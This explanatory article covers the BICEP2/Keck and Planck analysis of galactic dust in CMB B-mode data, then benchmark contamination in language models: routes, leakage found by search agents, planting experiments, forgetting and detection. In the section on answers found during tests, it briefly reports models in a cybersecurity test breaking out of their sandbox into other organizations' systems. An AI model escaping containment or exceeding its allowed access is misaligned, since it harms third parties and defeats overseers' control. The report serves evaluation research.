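*A Joint Analysis of BICEP2/Keck Array and Planck Data* (Ade, Aghanim and colleagues, 2015) made this comparison. It used a combined map from BICEP2 and the Keck Array, with noise of 57 billionths of a kelvin in each square degree, and Planck's maps in seven polarized bands from 30 to 353 GHz. Planck had to cover the whole sky, so its maps of this small field are much noisier. At 143 GHz, close to BICEP2's band, the noise is about twenty times higher.

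The South Pole team filters out slow drifts along each scan, which come mostly from the atmosphere, but this also removes some of the real sky pattern at large angular scales. Planck observes from space, where there is no atmosphere, so its maps keep that pattern. Ade and colleagues therefore blurred Planck's maps to the resolution of the South Pole telescopes and applied the same filtering, so that both sets of maps had lost the same features.

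They then calculated the cross-spectra of the combined 150 GHz map with each Planck band. These showed strong B-modes at 353 GHz, a weaker excess at 217 GHz, and nothing convincing at lower frequencies. The B-modes shared with the 353 GHz map were also much stronger than those in the 150 GHz map alone, as expected from dust.

Using the cross-spectrum also avoided much of Planck's noise problem. In a spectrum made from Planck data alone, both of the maps being multiplied contain Planck's noise. In the cross-spectrum, one of them is replaced by the very low-noise map from the South Pole. Dust was therefore detected far more clearly than in the Planck-only measurement of the year before.

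### The cleaning formula

The subtraction itself takes only a few lines of algebra. Call the combined South Pole map BK and Planck's 353 GHz map P. Let T be the power of the CMB's B-modes, including lensing, and D the power of the dust at 150 GHz. Power is a product of two amplitudes, so the factor of 25 enters once for each time the Planck map does:

BK×BK = T + D

BK×P = T + 25D

P×P = T + 625D

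This is the pair of equations from the two-frequency example, with *k* = 25 in place of 4, and a third equation besides. To remove the dust, multiply the second line by a = 1/25 = 0.04 and subtract it from the first:

BK×BK − a BK×P = (1 − a)T + (1 − 25a)D = 0.96T

The dust has gone, along with 4% of the CMB power. Dividing by 1 − a restores that 4%:

T = (BK×BK − a BK×P)/(1 − a)

Suppose that the sky contains no gravitational waves, leave lensing aside, and let the dust power at 150 GHz be 0.010 µK². The cross-spectrum with Planck is then 25 × 0.010 = 0.25. Four percent of 0.25 is 0.010, and the cleaned result is

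(0.010 − 0.04 × 0.25)/0.96 = 0

Now suppose that the dust in this field is only 22 times brighter at 353 GHz, while the analyst still uses 0.04. The cross-spectrum is 0.22, and

(0.010 − 0.04 × 0.22)/0.96 = 0.00125

An eighth of the dust remains after the subtraction and looks like signal. If the original 0.010 had been mistaken for r = 0.20, the remainder would be mistaken for an r of about 0.025. An error of only 12% in the ratio leaves this much dust, and an index of 1.44 instead of 1.59 would be enough to cause that error.

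Another version of the formula is less sensitive to this mistake. Instead of subtracting spectra, one can subtract the maps, which gives a cleaned map (BK − aP)/(1 − a), and then calculate its power:

(BK×BK − 2a BK×P + a² P×P)/(1 − a)²

With a true ratio of 22, this leaves only 0.00016, because the 12% mismatch is now squared. But the formula contains P×P, the spectrum in which Planck's noise is worst, and Ade and colleagues found that this version constrained r considerably less well. They preferred the simpler version, which amounts to the cross-spectrum of the original map with the cleaned one.

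Even with exactly the right ratio, the subtraction is correct only on average. The dust still adds scatter, so a cleaned spectrum is less precise than one from a sky without dust. Ade and colleagues included this scatter in their error bars and let the ratio vary within its uncertainty instead of fixing it at 25.

### What the joint fit found

For their main result, Ade and colleagues fitted all the spectra at once instead of subtracting one from another. The 150 GHz map and Planck's maps at 217 and 353 GHz gave six spectra (three from single maps and three from pairs), each in five multipole ranges between 20 and 200. The model included lensing at its expected strength, dust of unknown amount and gravitational waves of unknown strength.

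The fit detected dust at 5.1 sigma. For gravitational waves it gave r = 0.048 (+0.035/−0.032), with an upper limit of r < 0.12. The cleaning formula gave a slightly lower best value with nearly the same precision.

The BICEP2 team's original fit favored the best value of r over zero by a factor of billions. With dust in the model, the factor was only about 2.5. To see how often chance would produce a preference this strong, Ade and colleagues simulated skies with dust and lensing but no gravitational waves. About half of the simulations gave a best value above zero, as expected from noise, and 8% favored a positive r at least as strongly as the real data did.

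So the claim to have detected gravitational waves no longer held, and an r of 0.20 was now well above the upper limit. But the analysis did not prove that r is zero. The data were as compatible with an r of 0.05 as with no gravitational waves, and even 0.10 was within the limit. The experiment was not sensitive enough to distinguish these values. In the simulations with dust and no gravitational waves, the typical upper limit was 0.075. In simulations of the South Pole data alone, for a sky without dust, it was 0.03. Most of that difference came from the noise in Planck's maps, which limited how well anyone could measure the dust.

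The new value also removed the conflict with Planck's temperature data, which limited r to below 0.12 when expressed at the same scale, so the standard cosmological model no longer needed an extension.

The best model matched the data only moderately well. Chance would produce a worse match about 6% of the time, and the largest deviations came from the noisy Planck-only spectrum at 353 GHz. BICEP2's data alone gave a higher r than Keck's alone, although the two telescopes had observed nearly the same patch at the same frequency. A gap that large appeared in about one in ten of the dust-only simulations. Neither result is alarming, but the best value of r, 0.048, is small enough that fluctuations of this kind could account for it.

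The joint paper reports a detection of lensing at 7.0 sigma, a figure easily confused with the BICEP2 team's original one. When Ade and colleagues let the strength of lensing vary too, they found 1.13 ± 0.18 times the predicted strength. This was the most significant direct measurement of lensing in B-modes at the time.

### What the fit had to assume about dust

Planck's B-mode measurement at 353 GHz was too noisy in this field to determine the dust spectral index, so Ade and colleagues used a value of 1.59 ± 0.11, based on the patches at intermediate latitudes. The BICEP2 field lies farther from the plane of the galaxy, so its dust could be different. As a check, they measured the index of the dust's total brightness in the BICEP2 field and found the same value. That is reassuring, although the check covered all the light from the dust and not just the polarized part.

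They also repeated the fit with other values. Changing the index by some amount δ multiplies the brightness ratio between the two bands by about (353/150)^δ, which gives the middle column here:

| Assumed dust index | Implied ratio, 353 to 150 GHz | Best value of r |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | about 20 | 0.021 |
| 1.59 | 25 | 0.048 |
| 1.9 | about 33 | 0.073 |

In the cleaning formula, a higher assumed ratio means that the pattern in Planck's map corresponds to less dust at 150 GHz. The analyst therefore subtracts less and attributes more of the remainder to gravitational waves.

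The best value of r more than triples across this range, so the index matters greatly for determining whether r is 0.02 or 0.07. It matters much less for the 2014 claim, because even an index of 1.9, nearly three error bars above the adopted value, leaves r well below 0.20.

A second assumption was that the dust has the same pattern at both frequencies, so that the 353 GHz map is an exact, brighter copy of the dust at 150 GHz. This fails if the index varies across the field, because some clouds then brighten more than others. The resulting mismatch, called decorrelation, lowers the cross-spectrum, so the fit underestimates the dust.

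In the worked example, a 10% loss of correlation reduces the cross-spectrum from 0.25 to 0.225 and leaves 0.00104 after cleaning, about a tenth of the original dust. Ade and colleagues simulated a loss of the same size and found that the best value of r rose by 0.018 on average. The rise is proportional to the loss, which Planck's data had limited to at most 7%. Decorrelation could therefore have raised r by at most about 0.013, or about a quarter of the 0.048.

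Ade and colleagues also left out the 217 GHz data, varied the slope of the dust spectrum with angular scale, and added synchrotron radiation along with Planck's low-frequency bands. None of these changes moved r much. When they replaced their idealized dust with patches from a more realistic model of the galaxy, the results were still unbiased on average, though one of the 139 simulated patches gave a false detection of gravitational waves at 3.3 sigma. They attributed the false detection to an unlucky combination of CMB and noise, since the same combination had also given an unusually high result with the idealized dust.

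### Limits since 2015

The South Pole team has since measured the dust with its own telescopes as well. It gradually moved the Keck Array's receivers from 150 GHz to 95 and 220 GHz, and in 2016 a larger telescope, BICEP3, began observing at 95 GHz with about 2,500 detectors. Together, the maps at 95 and 220 GHz provide the contrast that BICEP2 lacked. *Constraints on Attractor Models of Inflation and Reheating* (2025) lists the successive limits after the joint analysis:

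| South Pole data used | Upper limit on r |
|---|---|
| Joint analysis of 2015 (observations through 2013) | 0.12 |
| Through 2014 | 0.09 |
| Through 2015 | 0.062 |
| Through 2018 | 0.036 |

The last of these has an uncertainty on r of 0.009, about a quarter of that in the joint analysis. The joint analysis's best-fit r in 2015, 0.048, is now above the upper limit, so its slight preference for a positive r was probably due to a fluctuation, leftover dust, or both.

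Other groups have reanalyzed the same B-mode data with somewhat different methods and obtained limits on r of 0.032 and 0.034. The second comes from *Inflation at the End of 2025* (2025), which combined the South Pole data with new measurements from two other telescopes. The new measurements did not change the limit. The small differences between 0.032, 0.034 and 0.036 therefore reflect choices in the analysis and are not progress.

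No tighter limit from new B-mode data has appeared since. In September 2026, *The Simons Observatory* (Harrington, Gerras and colleagues, 2026) still gave 0.036 as the tightest. *Status of BICEP Array and Integration of the 220/270 GHz Receiver* (Steiger, Ade and colleagues, 2026) reports that the South Pole team is preparing its next result, which will include observations through 2024. Twelve years after the announcement, nobody has detected primordial gravitational waves in the CMB.

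*BICEP/Keck XX* (Ade, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) puts the highest primordial B-mode power allowed by the limit of 0.036 at about a tenth of the dust power at 150 GHz in the same field. A search for a still weaker signal therefore has to remove contamination more than ten times stronger than the signal. Steiger and colleagues attribute more than 20% of the uncertainty on r in the current limit to the random variation of the dust, a share that better detectors at 95 and 150 GHz alone would not reduce.

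### Separating the maps

The limits above all come from spectra. In *BICEP/Keck XX*, the team instead separates the maps into CMB and dust before calculating the power. With two maps, this gives the cleaned map from the formula above, (BK − aP)/(1 − a). The team generalized the method to every South Pole frequency through 2018 plus four Planck bands. They modeled each map as the CMB plus a known multiple of one dust map, then solved for the CMB and dust maps that best fit all the observations, giving less weight to the noisier ones.

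The advantage of this method is that it produces maps that can be inspected directly. The dust map shows long filaments, which also appear in maps of hydrogen gas and in data from another telescope. The B-modes in the CMB map are about half lensing and half noise at the angular scales where gravitational waves would be strongest. The method also avoids the spectrum-based fit's assumption that the dust signal follows a smooth curve in angular scale, which may well not hold for real dust in one small field.

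Ade and colleagues found the two methods consistent, with a correlation of 84%. This is good evidence against mistakes in the calculation but weaker evidence about the dust, because both methods start from the same observations. The new method also takes its dust index from the older fit and assumes that the index is the same everywhere in the field. If that assumption is wrong, both methods could be wrong even though they agree.

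### Dust that one number cannot describe

What happens if the index does vary? Take the worked example again, with a dust power of 0.010 at 150 GHz throughout the field, but let the dust in one half be 20 times brighter at 353 GHz and in the other half 30 times. The average ratio is still 25, and the cross-spectrum is still 0.25. The spectrum of Planck's map alone, however, depends on the squares:

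P×P = 0.010 × (20² + 30²)/2 = 6.5

An analyst who assumes a single ratio and estimates it by dividing P×P by BK×P gets 26. With a = 1/26, the cleaning formula leaves about 0.0004, or 4% of the dust. By the same rough conversion as before, that would look like an r of 0.008. Nobody would have noticed an error of that size in 2014, but it is close to the uncertainty of the current limit and several times larger than the uncertainty that the next experiments aim for.

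Liu, Azzoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Simons Observatory*, studied this problem for a new set of telescopes in Chile. The observatory's small telescopes will cover six frequency bands from 27 to 280 GHz and are meant to measure r to within 0.002 or 0.003. Liu and colleagues simulated what the telescopes would observe if r were zero. They took a dust model based on Planck's maps and scaled the variation of the index across the sky in eleven steps, from none to twice the original amount, with 100 simulated skies at each step. Then they estimated r from each sky with a method that already allows for modest variation of the index.

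The method worked well over much of this range, but as the variation grew, a false signal appeared, reaching an r of about 0.03 in the most extreme case. That is more than ten times the observatory's target precision and nearly as large as the current upper limit on r.

Liu and colleagues traced the false signal to the dust's angular power spectrum, which changes shape slightly with frequency. Where the spectral index is high, the dust brightens faster with frequency, so those regions contribute more to the high-frequency maps than to the low-frequency ones. If the fitted model does not capture the resulting change in shape, what remains after subtraction can resemble the spectrum expected from gravitational waves. The effect depended mainly on how the index and the brightness of the dust vary together, and hardly at all on the detailed pattern of the brightness.

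The figure of 0.03 comes from the most extreme case, which is near the edge of what the data permit, though Liu and colleagues regard it as still consistent with them. That case has a spread of about 0.3 in the index. Planck's 400 patches differed by 0.17, part of which was noise, but each patch was 20 degrees across and would have averaged out finer variation. The loss of correlation between 217 and 353 GHz reached 1.2% in the extreme simulations, whereas Planck's limit over most of the sky is 0.9%, with an uncertainty of about half a percentage point.

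Observations of the cleaner parts of the sky do not yet agree. The South Pole team has found no significant decorrelation in its field, but the team behind the balloon experiment SPIDER has reported evidence that the dust spectrum varies in similar regions. Liu and colleagues also found that more flexible dust models can recover the correct r under a wide range of conditions. These models usually give larger error bars, because each extra property of the dust has to be estimated from the same data.

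A false signal of the kind in these simulations pushes r up, so an upper limit would still be valid but looser than it could have been. A claimed detection at r = 0.02 or 0.03 would be doubtful, because the dust alone could have produced it. Assuming too low an index causes the opposite error, because the subtraction then removes some of the real signal along with the dust and makes the upper limit too tight.

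Better dust maps would help with both kinds of error. According to Steiger and colleagues, the dust pattern in the existing Keck Array maps changes visibly between 220 and 270 GHz, which is a reason to measure at both. Those maps also cover about 200 square degrees less than BICEP3's, so they can't be used to clean all of its field. The team is building a larger receiver for the two frequencies. In August 2026 it had seven of its twelve detector modules, and the team planned to install the rest before the 2027 season. Its only 270 GHz module had an efficiency of about 12%, compared with roughly 30% for the 220 GHz modules, and the team intends to replace it. With the complete receiver and help from the South Pole Telescope in removing the lensing B-modes, the team expects to measure r to within about 0.001 by 2034. That projection assumes the dust does not decorrelate.

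## How test items reach a model, and how much they raise its score

Test questions can reach a language model by several routes, whereas dust affects every telescope in the same way, through light from grains in the galaxy. A countermeasure that blocks one route may do nothing about another. The effect on the model's score also varies, from no change to nearly perfect marks.

### Five types of contamination

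Angulo and colleagues sort contamination by the countermeasure it defeats. Their taxonomy, published in August 2026, has five types, arranged so that the usual protection against each type fails against the next:

| Type | What gives the answer away | Protection that fails | Protection that can work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The test question itself, in any wording or language | Searching the training data for exact copies | Keeping the test private |
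| Derivative | The document behind the question | Keeping the test private | Controlling the sources, or asking questions that combine several of them |
| Temporal | A later report of how something turned out | Controlling the sources | Asking about matters still open when the training data ends |
| Distributional | Many problems built on the same template | Writing new questions after the training data ends | Changing names and numbers, or generating fresh problems |
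| Acquired | An answer found during the test | Every protection applied to training data | Isolating the system and reading its logs |

If researchers write a medical test from case reports published on the web, a model may have trained on all of those reports and can recall the diagnosis instead of working it out. This is derivative contamination, and it can happen even if the researchers never release the questions. Temporal contamination occurs when, for example, a test asks a model to predict from older evidence which gene causes a disease, but the training data includes the later paper that identified the gene.

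Angulo and colleagues count a reworded or translated test question as direct contamination, even if no text search can find it, because keeping the test private would have prevented the exposure.

The scheme is new and still has flaws. Two outside coders applied it to model reports and benchmark papers and often disagreed on whether acquired contamination was possible in a given test. Hardly any of the documents discussed the derivative or distributional type, so the exercise barely tested those categories.

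### Routes through the training data

The simplest route is a copied file, for example from a site where developers share datasets. Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, looked for such copies in the public text collections they planned to train translation models on. They counted a test example as present if the longest match covered more than 70% of either the original sentence or its translation. About a tenth of the examples met this threshold, including 681 of 10,172 from a 2023 translation contest. Some of these matches may be harmless, since a match on the original sentence alone could be the web page it came from.

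Some benchmark makers store the answers separately from the questions, but a worked solution on a forum or homework site gives both, often with the reasoning. Medical exams are an extreme case. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* that exam-preparation sites, question banks and forums frequently repost questions from older medical benchmarks. Any of these pages can end up in a training set.

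Simple searches of training data can miss reworded copies of test questions. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for what they call semantic duplicates. These training texts are worded differently from a test question, but a model that learns to solve them can also solve the question. Training on them is called soft contamination. For example, one problem in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python tasks, is to write a function that turns a list containing other lists into one plain list. In the training data they searched, the researchers found another function that does the same job with different variable names and a different method.

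Spiesberger and colleagues searched all of the post-training data and 1% of the pretraining data for Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish what they train it on. They found at least one semantic duplicate for every MBPP problem and for 76% of the problems from Codeforces, a site for programming contests. A language model judged the candidates, and in a check against human labels it wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the non-duplicates. With as many as 500 candidates per problem, that error rate could produce false matches for almost any problem, so they had a second model recheck the accepted pairs. The 100% for MBPP is less surprising because the benchmark consists largely of standard exercises that one would expect in any Python course.

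Translations are just as hard to spot. A Spanish version of a math test shares the original's numbers and answers but hardly any of its text. Angulo and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which training on reworded questions raised the scores of a model with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) to the level of the much larger GPT-4.

Test questions can also get into the smaller datasets that developers use for post-training. Olmo 3's developers used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and is rewarded for correct answers. Their problem set contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles on which they also reported the model's score. Spiesberger and colleagues found the copies, and the Olmo team has since corrected the error. Outsiders could find it only because the data was public, so the developer of a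 closed model could make the same mistake without anyone outside the company noticing.

Developers also train models on text written by other models. If a model that writes practice problems has memorized a benchmark, some of its problems may be benchmark questions with the names changed, and the developer may never find out. To imitate this route, Spiesberger and colleagues generated variants of test questions from MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles told as stories, and had Claude Opus 4.5 write solutions for a smaller model to learn from. They expect closed training sets to contain more duplicates than Olmo's, because developers now often create reworded versions of their data on a large scale.

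### Answers found during the test

A deep research agent is a language model that repeatedly searches the web and reads the pages it finds until it can answer a question. Wang and colleagues studied how often such agents come across the test they are taking. In one example, an agent called Tongyi DeepResearch was working on a medical question when it opened a page on the homework site Chegg that contained both the question and its answer. It dropped its own reasoning and gave the answer from the page.

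Wang and colleagues ran this agent on six medical benchmarks. On MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, it found the question together with its answer in 507 of 2,089 cases, nearly a quarter. On the other five benchmarks, the share was between 1% and 8%. For the MedMCQA questions it found, the agent's provisional answer was correct 19% of the time when it opened a page with the answer, and 79% of the time one step later. The 19% somewhat understates what the agent could do unaided, because steps without a provisional answer were counted as wrong.

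The effect on the total score was much smaller. Web search raised the agent's MedMCQA score from 72.5% to 87.3%. Without the 507 leaked questions, its score with search was about 85%. If those questions were about as hard as the rest, leaked answers added only two or three of the 15 points, and ordinary research added the others.

Wang and colleagues estimate the inflation at up to 4%, based on 149 biology and chemistry questions in the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam. This matches the gap between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its score on those for which no benchmark-related page appeared in the search results (20.8%). But the agent found the actual answer to only three of the questions, which could add at most two points to its score. Chance or a difference in difficulty probably explains the rest of the gap.

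A high leakage rate does not always inflate scores much. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, another medical benchmark. It scored 97% without web search, which left little room for improvement, and 99% with it. Valyu, an agent that seems to search curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, found no leaked answers on the same questions, but its leakage rate was 78% on a benchmark written from PubMed articles.

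An agent may not need the web to find an answer. In some programming tests, the task is to fix a bug in a real project whose version history may contain the later fix. Angulo and colleagues also describe an incident in July 2026 in which models taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment and into other organizations' systems. Accounts differ on whether the models reached an answer key. Since acquired contamination depends on what a system does in a particular run, a benchmark's makers cannot rule it out in advance. Whoever runs the test has to check for it and report what they find with the score.

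### Planting test questions on purpose

Comparing models released before and after a benchmark is a poor substitute for comparing exposed and unexposed versions of the same model. Newer models are usually more capable anyway, and a release date does not show what the training data contained. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) tried this comparison with a statistical correction for ability, but only to motivate a different design that makes the comparison within each test item. It concludes that contamination rarely changes rankings, which can stay the same if contamination raises all the competing models' scores by about the same amount.

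Kocyigit and colleagues ran one of the largest controlled experiments on contamination. They removed the test examples already in their data and trained two clean translation models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, on 325 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They then resumed training from saved intermediate versions, mixing in 1, 10 or 100 copies of each test example. They scored the models with BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a reference on a scale from 0 to 100.

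When each planted example included both the sentence and its translation, scores rose by up to 9 points for the smaller model and up to 30 for the larger one. On average, the larger model gained 2.5 times as much. The planted examples are good translations, so they could also have made the models better translators. To check this, Kocyigit and colleagues tested the models on the following year's contest, whose items they had not planted. Average gains were up to 26 points larger on the contaminated test than on the new one, so most of the improvement was score inflation.

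Planting the original sentences and their translations together, in the format of the test, raised scores much more than planting either alone, which produced small and inconsistent gains. Planting both in separate places had more effect than planting only the translations, but less than planting them together. A model also needs some relevant ability before exposure can help it. For three languages deliberately left out of the training data, including Wolof and Yoruba, scores stayed below 2 even with 100 copies.

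Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, measured the effect of repetition on multiple-choice questions. They mixed questions from seven benchmarks into the training data, repeated some groups more often than others, and kept 10,000 questions out entirely. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, which is known as the Chinchilla ratio and makes efficient use of a fixed computing budget. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

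| Parameters | Never seen | Seen 4 times | Seen 12 times | Seen 144 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42 | 48 | 57 | 96 |
| 350 million | 45 | 56 | 70 | 96 |
| 774 million | 49 | 65 | 81 | 96 |
| 1.6 billion | 52 | 68 | 82 | 95 |

Four repetitions of the planted test questions added 6 points to the smallest model's score and about 16 points to each of the two largest models' scores. The planted text was a tiny part of the training data. For the 774-million-parameter model, one copy of 10,000 questions was about 0.003% of all training tokens.

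A vague memory of the right option may be enough to answer a multiple-choice question, but writing out a solution takes much more. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on web text mixed with up to 3,162 copies of the test questions and solutions from MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems. Models trained on 10 copies or fewer solved almost none of the problems, while those trained on around 100 copies got nearly perfect scores. Even for the largest of these models, 100 copies make up about 2% of the training data, which is a large share.

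Training on the test had a measurable effect well before it raised the score. After training on even a single copy, most of the models predicted the tokens of the reference solutions better than any amount of training without the test should have allowed, according to the trend that Schaeffer and colleagues fitted. It is therefore possible to show that a model has trained on a test even when doing so did not raise its score.

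The high threshold makes sense because a model reciting a memorized solution can go wrong at any token. If it reproduces each token correctly with probability *p*, it completes a solution of *T* tokens with probability *p*^*T*. At *p* = 0.99, that is 37% for 100 tokens and 2% for 400. In heavily contaminated models, *p* rises as the model recites the solution, because each correct token narrows down what comes next. If *p* rises quickly enough, the model can recite very long solutions.

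Random token choices interrupt a model's recall of memorized answers. A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks a token other than the most probable one. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the score by a factor of 40 for a model trained on 1,000 copies of the test, while models with little or no contamination lost only about half of their already very low scores.

The larger models in Singh's *LeakScale* experiment, with 7 and 31 billion parameters, gained much less, between 3 and 11 points. With four options per question, a model that recalls a share *m* of the answers and guesses the rest should score *m* + (1 − *m*)/4. The best score was 35.7%, which corresponds to recalling about 14% of the answers after each one had appeared 64 times in training. Singh used different settings for temperature and adapter strength in the four cases, so the results do not show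 whether the larger model memorizes better.

### Forgetting

Most of these experiments tested the models soon after exposure or spread the planted questions throughout training. In a real model's training, a test question may appear early and be followed by trillions of other tokens. Bordt and colleagues found that this later training can erase the effect completely.

One experiment planted test questions in a short early stretch of training for a model with 124 million parameters. Right after that stretch, the model did much better on these questions than on new ones, but the advantage shrank as training went on. After further training on five times the Chinchilla amount of fresh text, even questions that had appeared 144 times gave no measurable advantage. Many recent models are trained on more than ten times the Chinchilla amount.

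The effect also appeared in a larger model. Bordt and colleagues took a partly trained version of OLMo-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, and showed it the questions from four benchmarks four times each. Its accuracy rose by an average of 17 points. They then continued normal training for 13% of the remaining time, and 87% of the gain disappeared. About 2 points of the gain remained on two of the benchmarks, and nothing measurable remained on the other two.

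Part of the explanation is weight decay, a technique that shrinks all of a model's parameters slightly at every training step. It also shrinks whatever earlier steps contributed to them. If the learning rate is γ and the decay setting is λ, the share of a contribution that survives *T* steps is

(1 − γλ)^*T* ≈ e^(−γλ*T*)

With a constant learning rate of 0.0003 and weight decay of 0.1, about 5% of a training step's contribution to the model's weights is left after 100,000 more steps. Using this kind of calculation, Bordt and colleagues estimate that OLMo-7B has probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data, and Meta's Llama 3 405B the first 10%. The formula is only a rough guide, because early steps also influence the direction of later ones, but in their experiments models forgot faster than it predicts.

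How much a model forgets depends on when it saw the test questions and how much fresh text followed. When Bordt and colleagues repeated the same 100 million tokens instead of supplying fresh text, the forgetting stopped before it was complete. Their models also remembered questions best when the repetitions were spread evenly over training. Kocyigit and colleagues found the same for translation. In one case, a burst of test examples early in training raised the BLEU score to about 70, and it fell back to about 40 over the next 100,000 steps. Evenly spread copies caused no such peak but had the largest effect at the end. Developers usually shuffle their data, so copies from the web will tend to be spread out too. Test questions in post-training data, like the ZebraLogic puzzles, come so late that little fresh text follows to displace them.

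### What post-training does to a forgotten question

A gain that has disappeared by the end of pretraining can come back after post-training. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) trained two versions of each of four models, with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, on another 25 billion tokens. For one version, they put five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP test questions into the first 2 billion tokens. By the end of this training, the contaminated and clean versions scored about the same. Both versions then received identical post-training on separate practice problems, with no test questions included. Afterward, the contaminated version scored more than 2 points higher in nearly every case, and about 4 points higher in one.

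These differences are small. The GSM8K test has about 1,300 questions, so the margin of error on the difference between two scores is nearly 4 points if one treats the scores as independent. No single comparison proves much, and the evidence is mostly that nearly all the differences are in the same direction.

When post-training consisted of fine-tuning on worked solutions, the contaminated models were ahead only on the leaked tests. When it consisted of reinforcement learning, they were also somewhat ahead on related tests that had not leaked. Kocyigit and Yildirim take this as a sign that the models had learned something generally useful. The mathematics result is weak evidence for this, because the related test, GSMPlus, consists of edited GSM8K questions, and remembering the originals may help with those too. The programming result is better evidence, because the related test, HumanEval,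 is a separate set of Python tasks.

In other experiments, fine-tuning instead weakened the effect of contamination. *Contamination Means Overestimation?* (2025) studied programming tasks with GPT-2, a much older and smaller model. Fine-tuning on up to 100,000 examples, repeated 50 times, removed the advantage from contamination. The advantage was visible with 500 examples and fewer than five repetitions, or with no fine-tuning. Schaeffer and colleagues likewise found that fine-tuning on the separate MATH practice problems made heavily contaminated models worse at predicting the test solutions, because they forgot some of what they had memorized.

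These results are compatible if a little fine-tuning helps a model use what it has memorized, but a lot of fine-tuning overwrites the memory. No experiment has tested this explanation across a range of modern models. Until one does, a clean result before post-training does not show that the finished model is clean.

### Practice or contamination?

Training on related problems can also teach the skill that the test should measure, and then the gain is real. Take a simple test question. One pipe fills a tank in 6 hours and another fills it in 4, so how long do they need together? The answer is 2.4 hours. Now consider four texts that might be in the training data:

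- an exact copy of the question, with its answer
- a paraphrase with the same numbers and the same answer
- the same problem with pipes that take 3 and 6 hours, and the answer 2
- a textbook chapter explaining that rates add, so that the pipes fill 1/6 + 1/4 = 5/12 of the tank per hour

The next table shows what a model could solve if it learned only the simplest useful lesson from each text. In the last column, the problem also includes a leak that would empty the full tank in 12 hours, so the answer becomes 3.

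| Training text | Simplest lesson | Test question | New numbers | With a leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | This wording goes with 2.4 | Yes | No | No |
| Paraphrase | These facts go with 2.4 | Yes | No | No |
| New numbers | Multiply the two times and divide by their sum | Yes | Yes | No |
| Textbook chapter | Rates add, and a leak counts as negative | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All four texts can raise the score on the original question by the same amount. They differ only in what else the model can do afterward.

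Schaeffer and colleagues' small models behaved as in the first row. When the researchers reworded the MATH problems or changed the numbers, the models' scores fell to zero or nearly zero, however many copies they had trained on. These models could solve almost none of the problems without having trained on them. Larger models behave more as in the second row. In *LeakScale*, paraphrasing the questions barely changed the advantage. *CleanScore* (2026) describes a model that had learned nearly a fifth of the leaked items, although comparing its scores on the public questions and on fresh versions of them did not reveal this.

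The soft-contamination experiments belong in the third row. Spiesberger and colleagues divided 250 MuSR questions into two halves, trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of one half, and tested it on the original questions from both. Accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88% on both halves. The model had not trained on any version of the questions in the second half, so its improvement there came from learning something that works for MuSR puzzles in general, not from memorizing answers. Training on the most similar texts that were not duplicates made little difference.

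Spiesberger and colleagues tested whether the model had become better at reasoning or only at MuSR by giving it a different set of detective puzzles, and its score there stayed at about 28%. They call this pattern shallow generalization, which means improvement on new questions from the same benchmark but not on related benchmarks. The evidence that the model didn't improve on related benchmarks is weak, because it was hardly better than random guessing on the detective puzzles to begin with. They may have been too hard to reveal a moderate improvement.

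They also tested a more realistic rate of duplication. From the MBPP search, they estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples duplicate any given test question, so they added four reworded versions of each of 125 MuSR questions to a set of 10,000 fine-tuning examples. After ten passes through the data, three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters scored 10 to 11 points higher than versions fine-tuned on clean data, on MuSR questions they had not seen in any form. For Olmo 3, part of that gap arose because the clean version got worse between the fifth and tenth pass. The rate is also realistic only for each question individually. Because all 125 had duplicates at once, MuSR puzzles made up 5% of the data, and the estimated rate comes from a benchmark of common programming exercises.

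Results on the other benchmarks were mixed. Reworded ZebraLogic puzzles hardly helped, and the most heavily altered ones lowered the score by more than 8 points. Reworded MBPP tasks raised the score on unseen MBPP tasks by 7 points and on HumanEval by almost 12, from 55% to 67%. Exact copies of the MBPP tasks produced no such gain on HumanEval. The HumanEval gain is only about twice its statistical uncertainty, but if it is real, the model learned some Python from the reworded tasks.

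A textbook chapter is normally a source of learning. It becomes contamination if the test's author took the pipe problem from one of the chapter's worked examples, because the chapter then contains a copy of the problem. A published report of a medical case is also contamination if it is in the training data and a test asks for reasoning about that case, even though the report teaches real medicine.

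The definitions draw this line in different places. Spiesberger and colleagues count a training problem as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test question, which includes more general problems with the same solution. By that standard, a good set of exercises contaminates many tests. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge the objection that a model may be perfectly useful if its training covers every common task. For Angulo and colleagues, whether a training problem counts as contamination depends on the ability the score is supposed to demonstrate. A company that needs routine Python functions has no reason to mind that a model trained on reworded MBPP exercises. But someone who takes the MBPP score as evidence that the model can write programs unlike any in its training data will overestimate that ability.

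## Finding contamination in the training data or in the model

A developer can search the training data for the test questions, but an outsider usually has only the model and must infer from its behavior whether it trained on them. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes three levels of access to a model. Some evaluators have its weights, some see only the probabilities it assigns to tokens, and users of most commercial models see only the finished text.

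### Matching word sequences

The usual search looks for n-grams, sequences of *n* consecutive words or tokens, that appear in both a test question and a training document. A program lists every n-gram in the question and flags the document if it contains more than a set fraction of them.

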